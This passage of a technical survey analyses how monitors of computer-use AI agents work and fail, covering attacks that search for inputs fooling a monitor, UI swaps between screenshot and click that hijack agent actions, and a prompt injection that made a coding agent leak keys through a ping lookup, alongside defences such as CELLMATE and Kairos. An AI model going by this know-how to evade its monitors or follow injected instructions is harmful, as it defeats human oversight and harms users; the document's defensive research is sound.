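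An attacker who controls a page can change a button's colour, wording or surroundings and test each version against a copy of the monitor until one passes. If each version independently has a 1 per cent chance of passing, the chance of finding one that works within n attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which reaches 50 per cent after 69 attempts and 99 per cent after 459. The attacker can then use the successful version for every click, and if the monitor always returns the same result for the same input, it will miss every one.

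An attacker without a copy of the monitor would have to experiment on the real system, where failed attempts could raise an alarm. Limiting the number of attempts and keeping the monitor's details private would therefore help. Even with both measures, the monitor's average error rate on ordinary screens doesn't bound its error rate on screens that an attacker designed.

### Keystrokes

Key presses have no coordinates, so they require a different check. To interpret the Return key, the monitor has to identify the element that has the keyboard focus. The accessibility tree normally records this, whereas a screenshot may show only a thin cursor or a faint outline.

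Keyboard shortcuts can turn a typed character into a command. If a user has switched on Gmail's shortcuts, pressing "#" outside a text box deletes the selected message. An agent typing a note that contains "#" can therefore delete an email if the text box has lost focus. To catch this, the monitor needs information about both the focus and the application's current shortcuts, which the user may have changed.

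Autofill inserts text that the agent never typed. An agent might type "jo" in the "To" box of an email and press Return to accept the first suggestion. The application chooses the recipient, and the monitor sees only two letters and a Return. In a browser, one selection can fill in a name, an address and a payment card, including in fields that have scrolled out of view. A monitor that has to check a recipient or an address should read the completed fields just before the agent submits them, rather than reconstruct them from the keystrokes.

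Text can also become a command because of where the agent enters it. A spreadsheet treats text that begins with an equals sign as a formula, and a browser loads the page at an address entered in its address bar. In a terminal, each line can be a program, and some terminals run a pasted line immediately if it ends with a line break. Terminals are an important gap in click-based defences. Liu, He and colleagues note that all 52 computer-use tasks in CUAHarm, a test of whether agents will do harmful things, take place in a terminal.

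### Why a monitor can't predict every command

A monitor can read every character of a typed command and still be unable to determine what it will do. Some commands are easy to assess, such as a request to list the files in a folder, which is harmless on a normal system. But a terminal's command language includes loops and conditions, so an agent that can type into it can write and run any program.

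Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns properties of what programs do, as opposed to how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has that property.

No monitor can always tell whether a command would ever delete the user's mailbox. Suppose one could. Take any program P that doesn't touch the mailbox, and give the monitor the command "run P, then delete the mailbox". This command deletes the mailbox if and only if P finishes, so the monitor's answer would reveal whether P finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

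The theorem assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, but far too many for a monitor to search, so the practical conclusion is the same. A command can also download and run another program, whose code doesn't appear in the text the monitor reads.

The theorem rules out a monitor that is right about every command, but not one that sometimes refuses a harmless command. A developer could allow only a short list of simple commands, with fixed options and no way to start another program.

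A monitor can also confine a command without predicting what it will do, if the operating system runs the command with no permission to change the mailbox. The system then checks each access when the program attempts it and refuses any that would delete mail. Each check only requires looking up one cell of Anderson's table, so the monitor doesn't have to work out in advance whether the program will attempt a deletion, which is undecidable in general.

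## Changes to the interface between the screenshot and the click

A monitor can identify a button correctly and still approve a harmful click, because the interface may change before the click arrives. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) fault, which also affects file paths. For example, a program with administrator rights might check that the user may write to a path and then open it to save a report. If the user replaces the file between the two steps with a link to the system's password file, the program overwrites the passwords.

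*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two standard fixes. The program can open the file first and do everything else through the reference it gets back, which keeps referring to that file even if the name later points to a different one. Or the operating system can check and open the file in a single call, so nothing can change in between.

An agent's click normally has neither protection. The screenshot is the check and the click is the use. The coordinates work like a file path, since they refer to whatever is at that position when the click arrives.

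### Clickjacking

Researchers studied this problem in people long before agents existed. In clickjacking, one website or program tricks a person into clicking a control that belongs to another. Huang, Moshchuk and colleagues (2012), in *Clickjacking*, distinguished two guarantees that a system should provide:

- **Visual integrity** means that the person can properly see both the control and the pointer. An attacker breaks it by, for example, laying an invisible Facebook "Like" button over a button that offers a free iPad.
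- **Temporal integrity** means that the person has had time to understand what is under the pointer. An attacker breaks it by showing a harmless button and swapping in a sensitive one just before the click.

After a swap, the sensitive button is visible, but the person has already decided to click. Huang and colleagues compared this to a TOCTOU race that affects a human instead of a program.

In one simulated attack on people recruited online, a page asked for a double-click, and a window requesting access to the participant's Google data appeared under the pointer between the two clicks. Of 90 participants, 43 clicked "Allow". When the window ignored clicks for its first half-second, 1 of 89 did. When participants had to move the pointer out of the window and back in, none of 88 did.

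The InContext defence lets a website mark its sensitive controls. When the user clicks one, the browser compares a screenshot of that area with a separate drawing of the control by itself, and cancels the click if the two differ. The control must also have stayed visible and still for a minimum time. The prototype added at most about 31 milliseconds to a click.

Like the delay on access control gadgets, this minimum time suits people better than agents. If an attacker swaps a button one second after the screenshot, the new button will have been on display long enough to meet the minimum by the time the agent clicks. For an agent, the rule should require that the control hasn't changed since the screenshot the agent used to decide on the click.

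### The length of the gap

Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, timed Claude Opus 4.6 on ten OSWorld tasks. The gap between screenshot and action averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. The sample is small, but Qian, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found similar averages, between 4.18 and 15.43 seconds, for five Android agents. A faster model would shorten the gap, while longer reasoning or a monitor that holds each click for a person to review would lengthen it.

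Screens often change between the screenshot and the click, even without an attacker. In *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, Su, Shao and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on 100 OSWorld tasks and estimated from screen changes that 17.4 per cent of its actions were out of date by the time they arrived.

Xu calls the malicious version a visual atomicity violation. Let c be the coordinates of the click, T_obs the time of the screenshot and T_act the time of the click. A violation occurs if

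- at T_obs, c lies inside e*, the element the agent meant to click, and
- at T_act, a different element e_A, which the attacker controls, occupies c.

The first condition excludes grounding errors, and the second excludes accidents. Under a strict reading, the second also excludes an attacker who moves someone else's button under the click, which can be more dangerous.

Jiang and colleagues use a broader definition. Let Bind(a, s) be the element or value that action a refers to in state s. With s_c as the state at the check and s_u as the state at the use, the fault occurs when

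Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u).

This includes a "Buy" button that stays in place while the price beside it rises from $500 to $700.

### Attacks on desktops and phones

Xu tested three kinds of change, each made one second after the screenshot, with a malicious program already running on the user's desktop. The table shows the share of trials in which the attacker captured the agent's click.

| Change after the screenshot | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o | Qwen3.6-plus |
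|---|---|---|---|
| A window covers the whole screen | 66.7% | 100% | 100% |
| A window appears over the target button | 100% | 57.8% | 0% |
| An invisible layer in the web page intercepts the click | 100% | 91.1% | 100% |

The second attack failed against Qwen only because Qwen clicked slightly lower than Claude and missed the malicious window, which Xu had positioned for Claude. An attacker who knew where Qwen tends to click could move the window there.

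Despite these rates, the two window attacks add little to what a malicious program can already do on an ordinary X11 desktop. Such a program can send clicks to other windows, so it doesn't need to capture the agent's. It also gains little when the agent clicks on the program's window, because it could run the same code without the click. The race matters more when the attacker lacks the agent's access and can place a legitimate, sensitive control under the click.

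Android isolates apps from one another, but an app without sensitive permissions can bring another app to the front. In the attack that Qian and colleagues studied, a malicious app displays a harmless button, then opens a different app while the agent is still reasoning. When the agent taps where the harmless button was, Android delivers the tap to whatever is now there, which might be a "Purchase" button. The malicious app never taps that button itself, and none of the 67 scanners on VirusTotal flagged the app.

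Qian and colleagues changed the interface between the screenshot and the click on six open-source agents, and redirected single taps every time. They could lead each agent through at least ten of 15 harmful tasks, such as sending a text message or installing an app. When an unexpected dialog asked the agents to confirm a deletion, they approved it in 1 of 60 trials. But when the malicious app had first shown text that made a deletion seem part of the task, they approved it in 34 of 60. A confirmation dialog is therefore weak protection if the agent can answer it.

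Two common precautions helped the attacker. Forcing the agent to reason for longer gave the attacker more time. Restricting the agent to a list of apps made it return quickly to the malicious app whenever another app appeared, which made the next attempt easier.

### Comparing the screen again before the click

Xu proposes a defence that runs outside the agent and looks at the screen again just before each click. It cancels the click if any of three comparisons with the earlier state fails:

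1. **The target.** It cuts a square of 160 by 160 pixels around the click from both screenshots and computes their structural similarity, a standard measure on which identical images score 1. A score below 0.92 cancels the click.
2. **The rest of the screen.** It counts the pixels outside that square whose brightness has changed noticeably. More than 0.2 per cent cancels the click.
3. **The list of windows.** It looks for new windows with words such as "alert" or "security" in their titles.

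The defence stopped the window attacks on Claude in all 180 trials, 135 with overlays of various sizes and 45 with a window over the target. It took less than 0.1 seconds per click. The two image comparisons alone were enough to stop every attack. The window list check missed the window over the target because that window was already on the list, but hidden, at the time of the screenshot. An attacker could also get past this check by choosing another title for the window.

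The 30 trials without an attacker produced no false alarms, but they used a desktop with little on-screen activity. On a 1920 by 1080 screen, 0.2 per cent is about 4,100 pixels, a square roughly 64 pixels wide. An advertisement or a video would easily exceed that.

Su and colleagues tested their own version of the re-check on 49 web tasks with live dashboards, rotating images and games. The larger of their two agents completed 39.5 per cent of the tasks without the re-check and 33.3 per cent with it. The smaller agent's completion rate fell from 34.7 to 32.0 per cent. These differences aren't much larger than the variation between runs, but the re-check plausibly caused them, since pixels alone don't distinguish a harmless refresh from a change that makes the click wrong. On ordinary desktop tasks, the re-check did not reduce success.

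Su and colleagues instead use a small model that monitors the screen continuously and answers fixed questions, such as whether a dialog has appeared or the target has gone. It can interrupt the agent's reasoning or cancel a click. With it, the larger agent's success rate on the web tasks rose to 44.2 per cent, and the share of out-of-date actions on desktop tasks fell from 17.4 to 8.3 per cent. They designed the model for reliability, and as with any classifier, an attacker could look for changes it misjudges.

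Xu's defence stopped 1 of 45 clicks in the attack that puts an invisible layer in the web page, and only because an unrelated animation triggered it. The page looks the same in both screenshots and the list of windows hasn't changed, but the click now sends the order form to the attacker instead of the shop. The monitor can't distinguish the two states, yet they need opposite verdicts. They therefore fail the condition for correct decisions, and no stricter threshold or better image model would help. The monitor needs a view that includes the page's structure.

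### Monitoring the page's structure

Jiang and colleagues built a monitor with that view. They first tested ten open-source agents on nine artificial pages and five cases from real websites, with three kinds of change:

- **Layout.** An advertisement, dialog or rotating banner takes the place of the target.
- **Data.** A price, bid or stock level changes while the button stays where it is.
- **Expiry.** A login code or puzzle times out before the agent submits it.

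All ten agents failed every data and expiry case, and seven also failed every layout case. The other three passed the layout cases because they select an element through the page's structure instead of by coordinates. If the element moves, the agent still clicks it, and if the element disappears, the click usually fails. This method doesn't catch data changes, such as a new price for the item that the "Buy" button purchases.

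Some of these failures are mild. In two of the real cases, the agent had to report the current price of a share or of Bitcoin, and an answer a few seconds old counted as wrong. An attacker who wrote the whole page doesn't need a race, because the page's code can give any button any effect from the start. The results matter most for legitimate pages that change on their own and for pages where an attacker controls only one part, such as an advertisement.

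The defence uses two functions that browsers already provide. One reports when an element appears or disappears, or when its text or certain attributes change. The other reports when a visible element changes size. The monitor starts both functions when the agent observes the page and keeps them running while the agent plans. Immediately before the action, the monitor checks for reported changes. If there are any, it cancels the action and alerts the user; otherwise, the action goes ahead.

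Jiang and colleagues added the monitor to one of the vulnerable agents, a sample application from OpenAI, and ran each of the 14 cases ten times. Without the monitor, the agent failed all 14, and adding a warning about page changes to its instructions made no difference. With the monitor, the agent never acted on an out-of-date page, and each cycle took less than 0.05 seconds longer.

A cancelled action counts as a success, so a monitor that cancelled everything would also have scored perfectly. The evaluation did not measure how often the agent still finished ordinary tasks. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that advertisements and other harmless updates can cause unnecessary alerts, which could be frequent on a busy shopping site.

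Jiang and colleagues didn't test the invisible layer from Xu's experiment, and their monitoring might miss it. That layer was already in the page, hidden, when the agent took its screenshot. The attributes they list as monitored don't include the style setting that can reveal a hidden element, and a layer floating above a page doesn't resize anything beneath it. A page's code can also change what a button does without altering the button's element. The page's structure gives a much better view than a screenshot, but it still omits part of what determines the click's effect.

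### Why a later check leaves a gap

Suppose the monitor makes its last check at time t and the click takes effect at t + w. The monitor misses any change in between. Checking later, faster or once more can shorten w, but some time will always pass between the last check and the click unless the two are a single operation.

Jiang and colleagues measured w at about 0.13 seconds, compared with about 10 seconds of planning, so the monitor made the gap about 77 times shorter. It also made the gap harder to hit, because an attacker must now guess when planning will end. If planning takes between a and b seconds, with every duration equally likely, the best-timed change falls in the gap with probability

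w / (b − a).

With planning times of 10 to 15 seconds, this is 0.13 / 5, or 2.6 per cent. In real trials the attack succeeded less often, 2 times in 1,000 with a fixed delay and 3 times in 1,000 with a random delay.

That is reassuring for a single click, but less so if an attacker can keep trying. At 0.2 per cent per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. A change that comes too early cancels the action and alerts the user, but one that comes just after the click raises no alarm, so a patient attacker can aim slightly late. The attacker may not have to guess the timing, because the page's code can detect the pointer moving onto a button, which often happens just before the press.

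*One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026) separates four moments that a single measure of delay combines: the interface changes, the agent's software observes the change, the software commits to an action, and the application receives the action. Newer information can correct an action only before the software commits to it. In one test, an agent had to click a moving balloon. It always missed at higher speeds when it aimed at the balloon's original position, but always hit when its software updated the position just before committing, even though the model took equally long in both cases. If the balloon moves again after the software commits, the only thing that helps is delivering the click to the application faster.

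A monitor has to check an action after the software's last revision to it. If the software moves a click after the monitor has approved it, it will perform a click that the monitor didn't approve.

### What would close the gap

To close the gap, a component that controls the interface or the data has to check and act in one step. This component could be the browser, the application or the server behind it, and the requirements for the application differ in each case.

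| Method | What the application must provide | What else it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the interface during the check and the click | Almost nothing, as long as it tolerates a short pause | A browser or window system that can hold part of the screen still |
| Send the action to a named control with a version number | Named controls, a version number that changes whenever their meaning does, and a way to accept conditional requests | An agent that acts through these controls instead of coordinates |
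| Reject out-of-date requests | A server that stores versions, and compares them and writes in one step | Requests that include the version the agent saw |

Jiang and colleagues propose that browsers offer a brief freeze of one part of a page, which would suspend changes to its structure and layout and keep new overlays out. The freeze would have to last until the page had handled the click. If it ended as soon as the click joined the queue of waiting events, a change already in the queue could still run before the click. Xu notes that freezing the whole operating system would break programs that need to keep running. Freezing a page does not freeze the server behind it, so a shop's price can still change.

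*Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research system that implements part of this method. The system gives the agent a reference to each control in the accessibility tree and looks up the live control just before acting. If the control is missing, ambiguous or replaced, the system refuses the action and doesn't pick a similar control. Before a click by coordinates, it compares the current window arrangement with the one at the last screenshot. If they differ, it blocks the click and returns a new screenshot.

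The lookup and the action are still separate steps, so a small gap remains. Checking that the button is the same one is also not enough, because the rest of the form can change. Suppose the agent sees a coffee maker for $49 at checkout, and the quantity then changes so that the total becomes $98. The "Place order" button is still the same. With version numbers, this change might move the form from version 8 to version 9. The agent would ask the application to press the button only if the form is still at version 8, and the application would compare the numbers and either press the button or refuse, all in one step.

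*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes a working example for agents that edit shared files. Each file has a version number, and an agent must include the version it read with every write. If the file has changed since then, the system rejects the write and returns the differences, so the agent can plan again without rereading everything. An interface could return the new total in the same way.

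**Rejecting out-of-date requests.** Databases have long rejected out-of-date requests using optimistic concurrency control. *Global Coherence* (2026) explains that each proposed change records the version of everything it depended on. The system then checks those versions and makes the change in one atomic step, so nothing else can happen partway through. A shop could check orders this way, which would also catch price changes that never reached the page.

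However, the page, not the agent, usually writes the request. If the total changes to $98 after the screenshot but before the click, the page sends version 9. Because version 9 is current, the server accepts an order the agent never saw. The server can detect this only if the version the agent observed stays attached to the click and is sent with the request.

A version number can also be too strict, because it changes even when the total falls from $49 to $45. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (2026) describes a system that records the facts behind a decision and the conditions it depends on, such as a total of at most $50. If those conditions still hold after the facts change, the action can proceed. In the system's tests, developers wrote the conditions by hand. The target system still has to make the final comparison and carry out the action in one step.

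Few applications offer any of this to agents. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) observes that most systems were built for people, who send few requests, most of them correct. It proposes that changes stay tentative until the client confirms them. If a shop held each order this way, the monitor would have time to check it again before it became final.

Version numbers are only as reliable as the application that issues them. A malicious page can change what a button does without changing the version number, or report one total and submit another. The monitor has to examine what the page sends to catch this.

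## Checking network requests and other outputs instead of clicks

Almost every lasting change an agent makes through a website requires the browser to send something to the site's server. A monitor can therefore let the agent click freely and check what the browser sends. Most of this traffic is HTTP requests, and you can tell much more about an action's effect from a request than from a click. Each request has a method (usually GET to fetch something or POST to submit something), an address and sometimes a body with further details. For example, GitLab, a site for managing software projects, has an address for adding SSH keys, which give their holder access to a user's projects. A POST request to that address adds a key, whatever the button that triggered it looked like.

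Meng and colleagues built CELLMATE, a Chrome extension that checks network requests. They had tried to keep an agent off Hacker News by forbidding it to navigate there, but it reached the site through a search engine. Nobody can list every series of clicks that leads to a page, but each series ends with a request to the same site, so a monitor can block them all by refusing that request.

### Naming the action behind a request

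A website's developers know what a request to each address does, but an outsider often can't tell. CELLMATE therefore relies on an agent sitemap, a file that lists a site's security-relevant requests and names the action that each one performs. Part of the example for Amazon looks like this:

| Request | Action |
|---|---|
| GET the cart page | ViewCart |
| POST to the cart | UpdateCart |
| POST to the order address within checkout | PlaceOrder |

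An entry can also specify where to find a value that a policy needs. For example, the PlaceOrder entry specifies that the total is on the fourth line of the order summary on the checkout page.

Meng and colleagues expect developers to write and host these files, much as they already publish rules about which scripts their pages may load. The researchers wrote one for GitLab by hand, covering 51 operations, using the table that GitLab's software uses to match addresses to functions. Policies then allow the named actions, deny them or allow them on a condition.

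The rule "at most $50" passes through the system as follows.

1. The user types "Buy a coffee maker on Amazon for at most $50". A language model that receives only this task predicts which sites the agent needs. If the user had not named a site, CELLMATE would have granted no access.
2. The model receives Amazon's ready-made policies and selects the smallest sufficient set. This might include viewing the cart, updating it and placing an order up to a maximum amount, which the model sets to 50. A stranger's post can't influence the choice, because the model reads no web pages at this stage.
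3. CELLMATE shows the user the selected policies and the amount. The user can correct them before agreeing, and the permissions then stay fixed until the user changes them.
4. CELLMATE compiles the policies into a table with a verdict for each kind of request: allow, refuse or run a check. It refuses requests to unrelated sites, apart from a list of servers that Amazon needs for images and similar content.
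5. While the agent is at the checkout, a script in the page tracks the total and reports it to the extension, which stores the latest value.
6. The agent clicks "Place order" and the browser prepares the order request. The table calls for a check, which compares the stored total with 50. An order for $49 goes out, while the extension stops one for $51.
7. If the user has also set a maximum of one order, a counter records the purchase, and CELLMATE refuses a second $49 order.

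To keep the stored total current, each agent action should start only after the effects of the previous one have settled. Ensuring this in general requires the website's cooperation. For now, CELLMATE places a small proxy between the agent and the browser to slow down rapid changes. This makes an outdated total less likely, but a page on a slow connection could still lag.

Redesigning the page could also move the total to a different line, so Meng and colleagues recommend that developers give the total a permanent label.

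### What the tests of CELLMATE measured

Meng and colleagues tested policy selection on 209 shopping, travel and software tasks. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each chose exactly the right set of policies in over 94 per cent of tasks in every category. They did less well when they also had to fill in values such as a spending limit. On the 32 shopping tasks that required this, Claude got 31 entirely right, GPT 27 and Gemini 26. The user's confirmation in step 3 is therefore important, at least with models of that generation.

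The accuracy figures count all mistakes equally, but the mistakes have different consequences. In one case, a model left out the permission to rename a list, which would only have stopped the agent from finishing the task. In others, models selected more policies than the task needed, which gives an attacker more actions to misuse.

The researchers tested enforcement on two GitLab tasks: commenting on an issue and voting for an issue. They assumed that an attacker already had full control of the agent, and wrote 12 scripts that directly attempted the attacker's goals, such as deleting projects, stealing access tokens and registering the attacker's SSH key. CELLMATE blocked all 12.

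This result is good evidence that the extension enforces its table, and that evidence doesn't depend on whether a particular model falls for a particular trick. But every script needed an action the policy prohibited, so the result doesn't show how much harm an attacker could do with permitted actions. The tasks required permission to read and write issues. Unless the policy is limited to one project, a hijacked agent could use those permissions alone to copy a confidential issue into a public comment. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that CELLMATE doesn't judge what a permitted comment contains.

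The extension increased the time for a series of 11 page visits on GitLab from 13.93 seconds to 14.94 with 100 entries in the site map, and to 16.02 with 300. This adds 7.25 to 15 per cent, or about 0.1 to 0.2 seconds per page, which is small compared with the time an agent takes to choose its next action.

### Whether the mediation is complete

Meng and colleagues describe their design as "complete and stable mediation" because it checks all communication with a site at the HTTP layer, however the agent triggered it. The description is reasonable for HTTP requests in one browser session, but it isn't true of every effect the agent can have.

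Many sites use WebSockets for live updates. These are connections that stay open and carry messages in both directions. CELLMATE doesn't check these messages, which often have formats specific to one application. If a document editor sends its changes this way, an agent could delete a page of text without the monitor checking the change. The monitor could block the connection, but the editor might then stop working.

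An incomplete site map leaves another gap. If Amazon offered a one-click purchase at a different address and the map omitted it, the PlaceOrder check would never run. Meng and colleagues write that CELLMATE falls back to the status quo when a map is incomplete or wrong, which seems to mean that an unlisted request goes through if the task permits the site. Refusing unlisted requests would close the gap, but it would also break any page that relies on a harmless request missing from the map.

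The design also requires trusting the browser and assuming that no other extension interferes with requests. Anderson required a reference monitor to be small enough to analyze completely, and a full browser is far too large for that. An administrator can at least prevent users from installing other extensions. Building the check into the browser would remove the assumption about extensions, but not the need to trust the browser.

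CELLMATE stops misdirected clicks that lead to requests the policy forbids. Meng and colleagues also state that it blocks all attacks that manipulate the interface, because it never relies on the interface to interpret an action, but that claim is too strong. The $50 check takes its amount from the page, so it can still approve an order based on an outdated total. An attacker who moves a button under the agent's click can also trigger a permitted action that the user didn't want, such as an order for the wrong product at $45.

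CELLMATE mediates every HTTP request but identifies a request's effect only if someone has put that effect in the map. This is still much better than checking clicks. In the attack on Operator, the user's task did not justify access to Hacker News or the attacker's site, so CELLMATE would block both steps without having to detect the malicious post.

### Limiting the agent to certain sites

Google announced a simpler restriction for the agent in Chrome in December 2025. Browsers separate websites by origin, which is the combination of protocol, host name and port in an address. An agent that can read and click on every site where the user is logged in undermines this separation. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Google's account of its defences, describes Agent Origin Sets, which divide the sites relevant to a task into two groups:

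- The agent may read **read-only origins** but not act on them.
- It may read **read-writable origins** and also click and type there.

A gating function decides whether to approve each site the agent proposes. It doesn't receive web content, so a page can't give it instructions directly. If a page embeds content from an unapproved site, such as an advertisement, the browser can withhold that content from the model. When the model composes a web address itself, Chrome allows only known public addresses, because an address can carry private data to whoever runs the site.

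Unlike CELLMATE, this design needs nothing from the websites, so Google could apply it across the web at once. But it treats all actions on a site alike. After the gating function has made Amazon read-writable, the origin rule permits an order of any size. To guard against unwanted orders, Chrome uses a separate model to check whether each proposed action serves the user's goal, and before a purchase the agent tries to get the user's permission or asks the user to complete the last step. Both defences are less predictable than comparing a number with 50, because they depend on a model recognising what an action will do.

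According to Parker, the first version also tracked only the read-writable set, without the full design's separate category for sites that the agent may read but not change. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, a University of Washington study, demonstrates an attack in ChatGPT Atlas that steals data from one site through another. It also found the preconditions for this attack in Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity Comet, if an attacker's prompt injection succeeded. For Chrome, this finding is evidence of a possible vulnerability, not of a completed attack.

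### Holding effects at the edge of the machine

A check inside the browser can't cover the commands an agent runs or the files it edits elsewhere. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs a coding agent in a lightweight virtual machine and monitors it from outside. The virtual machine has three routes to the outside: the folder the agent works on, the network, and the terminal through which the user gives it a task. Whether the agent makes a tool call or runs a script it wrote itself, the monitor receives the same file operations and network requests.

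Kairos can release an effect, refuse it or defer the decision. Deferral is useful because a harmless action and the first step of an attack often look the same. Suppose a developer asks an agent to set up a software project, and a web guide tells the agent to install a hook, a small program that runs whenever someone records a set of changes. Many legitimate guides recommend hooks, but this hook will send the developer's private key to an attacker. Kairos writes the hook to a temporary layer, which the agent sees as part of the project folder although the real folder hasn't changed. When the agent records its changes, the hook runs and tries to send the key. Kairos refuses that request and, with this evidence, also discards the hook.

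How long Kairos can hold an effect depends on what the agent needs in return:

- **A file change** can go into the temporary layer, where the agent can keep building on it.
- **A request that returns only a confirmation** can wait while the agent continues with a stand-in reply.
- **A request whose answer the agent needs**, such as one that fetches a page, can't wait. Kairos has to decide before sending it.

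Hempel and colleagues distinguish confinement from authorisation. Confinement means that every effect goes through the monitor, that none becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and that nobody outside observes a refused effect. Confinement holds even if an attacker fully controls the agent, provided the monitor and host work correctly and the three routes are the only ones. The agent's connection to the company that runs its model is an exception, which Kairos records and lets through. Authorisation means releasing the right effects, which they don't guarantee.

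### What holding adds to blocking

The theory of runtime monitors gives a precise account of the advantage of holding an effect. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider analysed monitors that observe a program's actions one at a time and can stop the program before it takes a forbidden one. He proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are policies that rule out something bad ever happening.

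A policy is a safety property if every sequence of actions that violates it does so at a definite point, and nothing that happens afterwards can undo the violation. Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. A monitor can enforce this rule with two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", by stopping the program if it tries to send a message in the second state.

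Suppose a user wants an agent to change a delivery address only if it then sends a notice to the household. This rule isn't a safety property, because a change without a notice is forbidden but becomes permitted once the agent sends the notice. If a monitor that can only block actions allows the change, the agent may never send the notice. If the monitor blocks the change, it also stops agents that would have followed the rule.

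*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) describes four kinds of monitor. Truncation automata, like Schneider's monitors, can only stop a program. Suppression automata can also drop single actions, insertion automata can also add actions, and edit automata can do both. An edit automaton can enforce the address rule by withholding the change until the agent tries to send the notice, then releasing the change and then the notice. If the agent never tries to send the notice, the address stays as it was.

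Ligatti and colleagues require that everything a good monitor lets through obey the policy, and that the monitor preserve the meaning of action sequences that already obey it. A monitor that delays actions meets the second requirement only if the delay makes no difference to the program. They proved that if each permitted action must take effect before the monitor considers the next, and the program may attempt any sequence of actions, the monitor can enforce only safety properties, just as it could without its extra powers.

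For example, a user might want an agent to place an order only if it then saves the receipt. The monitor can't wait for the receipt before releasing the order, because the shop produces a receipt only after accepting the order. Kairos therefore has to allow or block some requests immediately.

Holding effects also doesn't solve the problem of leaks. Schneider showed that a rule against information flowing from one place to another can't be expressed as a condition on individual runs of a program. Whether a message reveals a secret depends partly on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different, and the monitor observes only what the program actually did. Monitors therefore enforce a stricter rule, such as forbidding the program to send anything after it reads the secret, which also blocks many harmless messages.

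### How Kairos decides, and how well

Kairos first applies a policy in which the operator lists trusted sources, sensitive data and the destinations that may receive it. Let G be the values that steer an effect, such as a recipient or a command, and T the values that the agent has received from trusted sources so far. Let ℓ be the highest sensitivity of any data in the effect, and c the highest sensitivity that its destination may receive. If no explicit rule forbids the effect, Kairos releases it at once when

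every value in G matches one in T, and ℓ ≤ c.

Otherwise, Kairos defers the effect to an "oracle", which may be a person or a language model. The oracle receives the user's task and a record of the agent's actions. It can release only effects that the policy deferred, so it can't override a refusal.

A new email address that an attacker puts in a web page will usually fail the first test, because no trusted source has supplied it. But Kairos compares values by their text, ignoring only differences in capitalisation and spacing. If a hijacked agent encodes a password before sending it, the monitor won't recognise it as sensitive. Hempel and colleagues exclude such deliberate disguise from their claims about authorisation.

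Kairos was tested on three collections of simulated tasks. AgentDojo is a standard test of prompt injection, AgentDyn has open-ended tasks, and in AutoDojo a language model keeps rewriting the attacks to get past the defence. The table gives percentages first without Kairos, then with it.

| Test | Agent's model | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4.1 | 47.0 → 2.7 | 82.7 → 85.1 |
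| AgentDyn | GPT-4o | 37.8 → 1.7 | 53.3 → 51.7 |
| AutoDojo | GPT-4o-mini | 52.4 → 8.8 | 66.7 → 65.3 |

Much of the system's usefulness comes from deferring to the oracle, another copy of GPT-4.1, when the policy can't approve an effect. A strict version that refused those effects instead was about as secure on AgentDojo, but completed only 42.7 per cent of ordinary tasks. When there was no attack, the policy approved 83 per cent of effects by itself, so few reached the oracle. The attacks that survived rewriting exploited tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the oracle treated the document's instructions as the user's own.

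Under attack, agents completed fewer of the open-ended tasks with Kairos (37.1 per cent) than without any defence (55.5 per cent), because later steps often depended on effects that Kairos was holding.

A major limitation of these results is that the tests didn't run inside a real virtual machine. An adapter converted each simulated tool call, including the tool's name and arguments, into an event for Kairos. The policy also specified whether each tool's action was reversible and which argument named the destination. At the real boundary, Kairos would receive only file operations and requests, so the tests don't establish how well it decides with less information. Hempel and colleagues measured only speed at the real boundary, where Kairos added about 1.9 milliseconds to a file operation and 1.2 to a request.

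An agent that works through a browser would probably be harder to support than one that writes code. The prototype can hold only one group of effects at a time and has to settle it before the next request that changes something. Web pages often send such requests in the background, for example to record what a visitor has viewed, so Kairos might have to settle each group almost immediately. A shop's page may also show an error if it needs an order number and receives a stand-in reply.

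The policy also wouldn't enforce the $50 rule by itself. If the operator has declared Amazon a trusted source and allowed it to receive the user's details, Kairos could release a $51 order as readily as a $49 one, because neither test checks the amount. If Amazon isn't on the list, the order goes to the oracle. The oracle may find the total in the pages the agent received earlier, but it can misread them, and a seller can put misleading text in them.

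### Combining checks on actions and system calls

A monitor can limit a program's system calls, its requests to the operating system, without understanding the program, but it doesn't learn why the program wants a file. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTKERNEL*, propose connecting this level to checks on the agent's stated actions:

1. Fast rules compare the requested tool and its arguments with the agent's permissions. If several policies apply, the agent receives only what all of them allow.
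2. If the rules don't settle the matter, a language model judges whether the action fits the user's goal, and may ask a person.
3. Before the tool starts, a privileged program lists the files, network destinations and name lookups that this action requires. It installs the list in the Linux kernel through eBPF, a facility for running small checking programs there. The limits also apply to any program that the tool starts, and AgentKernel pauses a process that exceeds them.
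4. Afterwards, AgentKernel compares a record of what happened with the agent's plan, which can expose an action that the agent reported but never took.

A real attack shows why the third step matters. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper, describes how instructions hidden in a code file made Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, read secret keys and then run "ping", a command that tests whether a computer is reachable. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out, but not before running ping. Ping first looks up the address of the computer it is given, and the attacker's instructions put the stolen keys in that computer's name, so the lookup itself sent the keys to the attacker. A list of permitted lookups would have stopped the leak even though the check on commands missed it.

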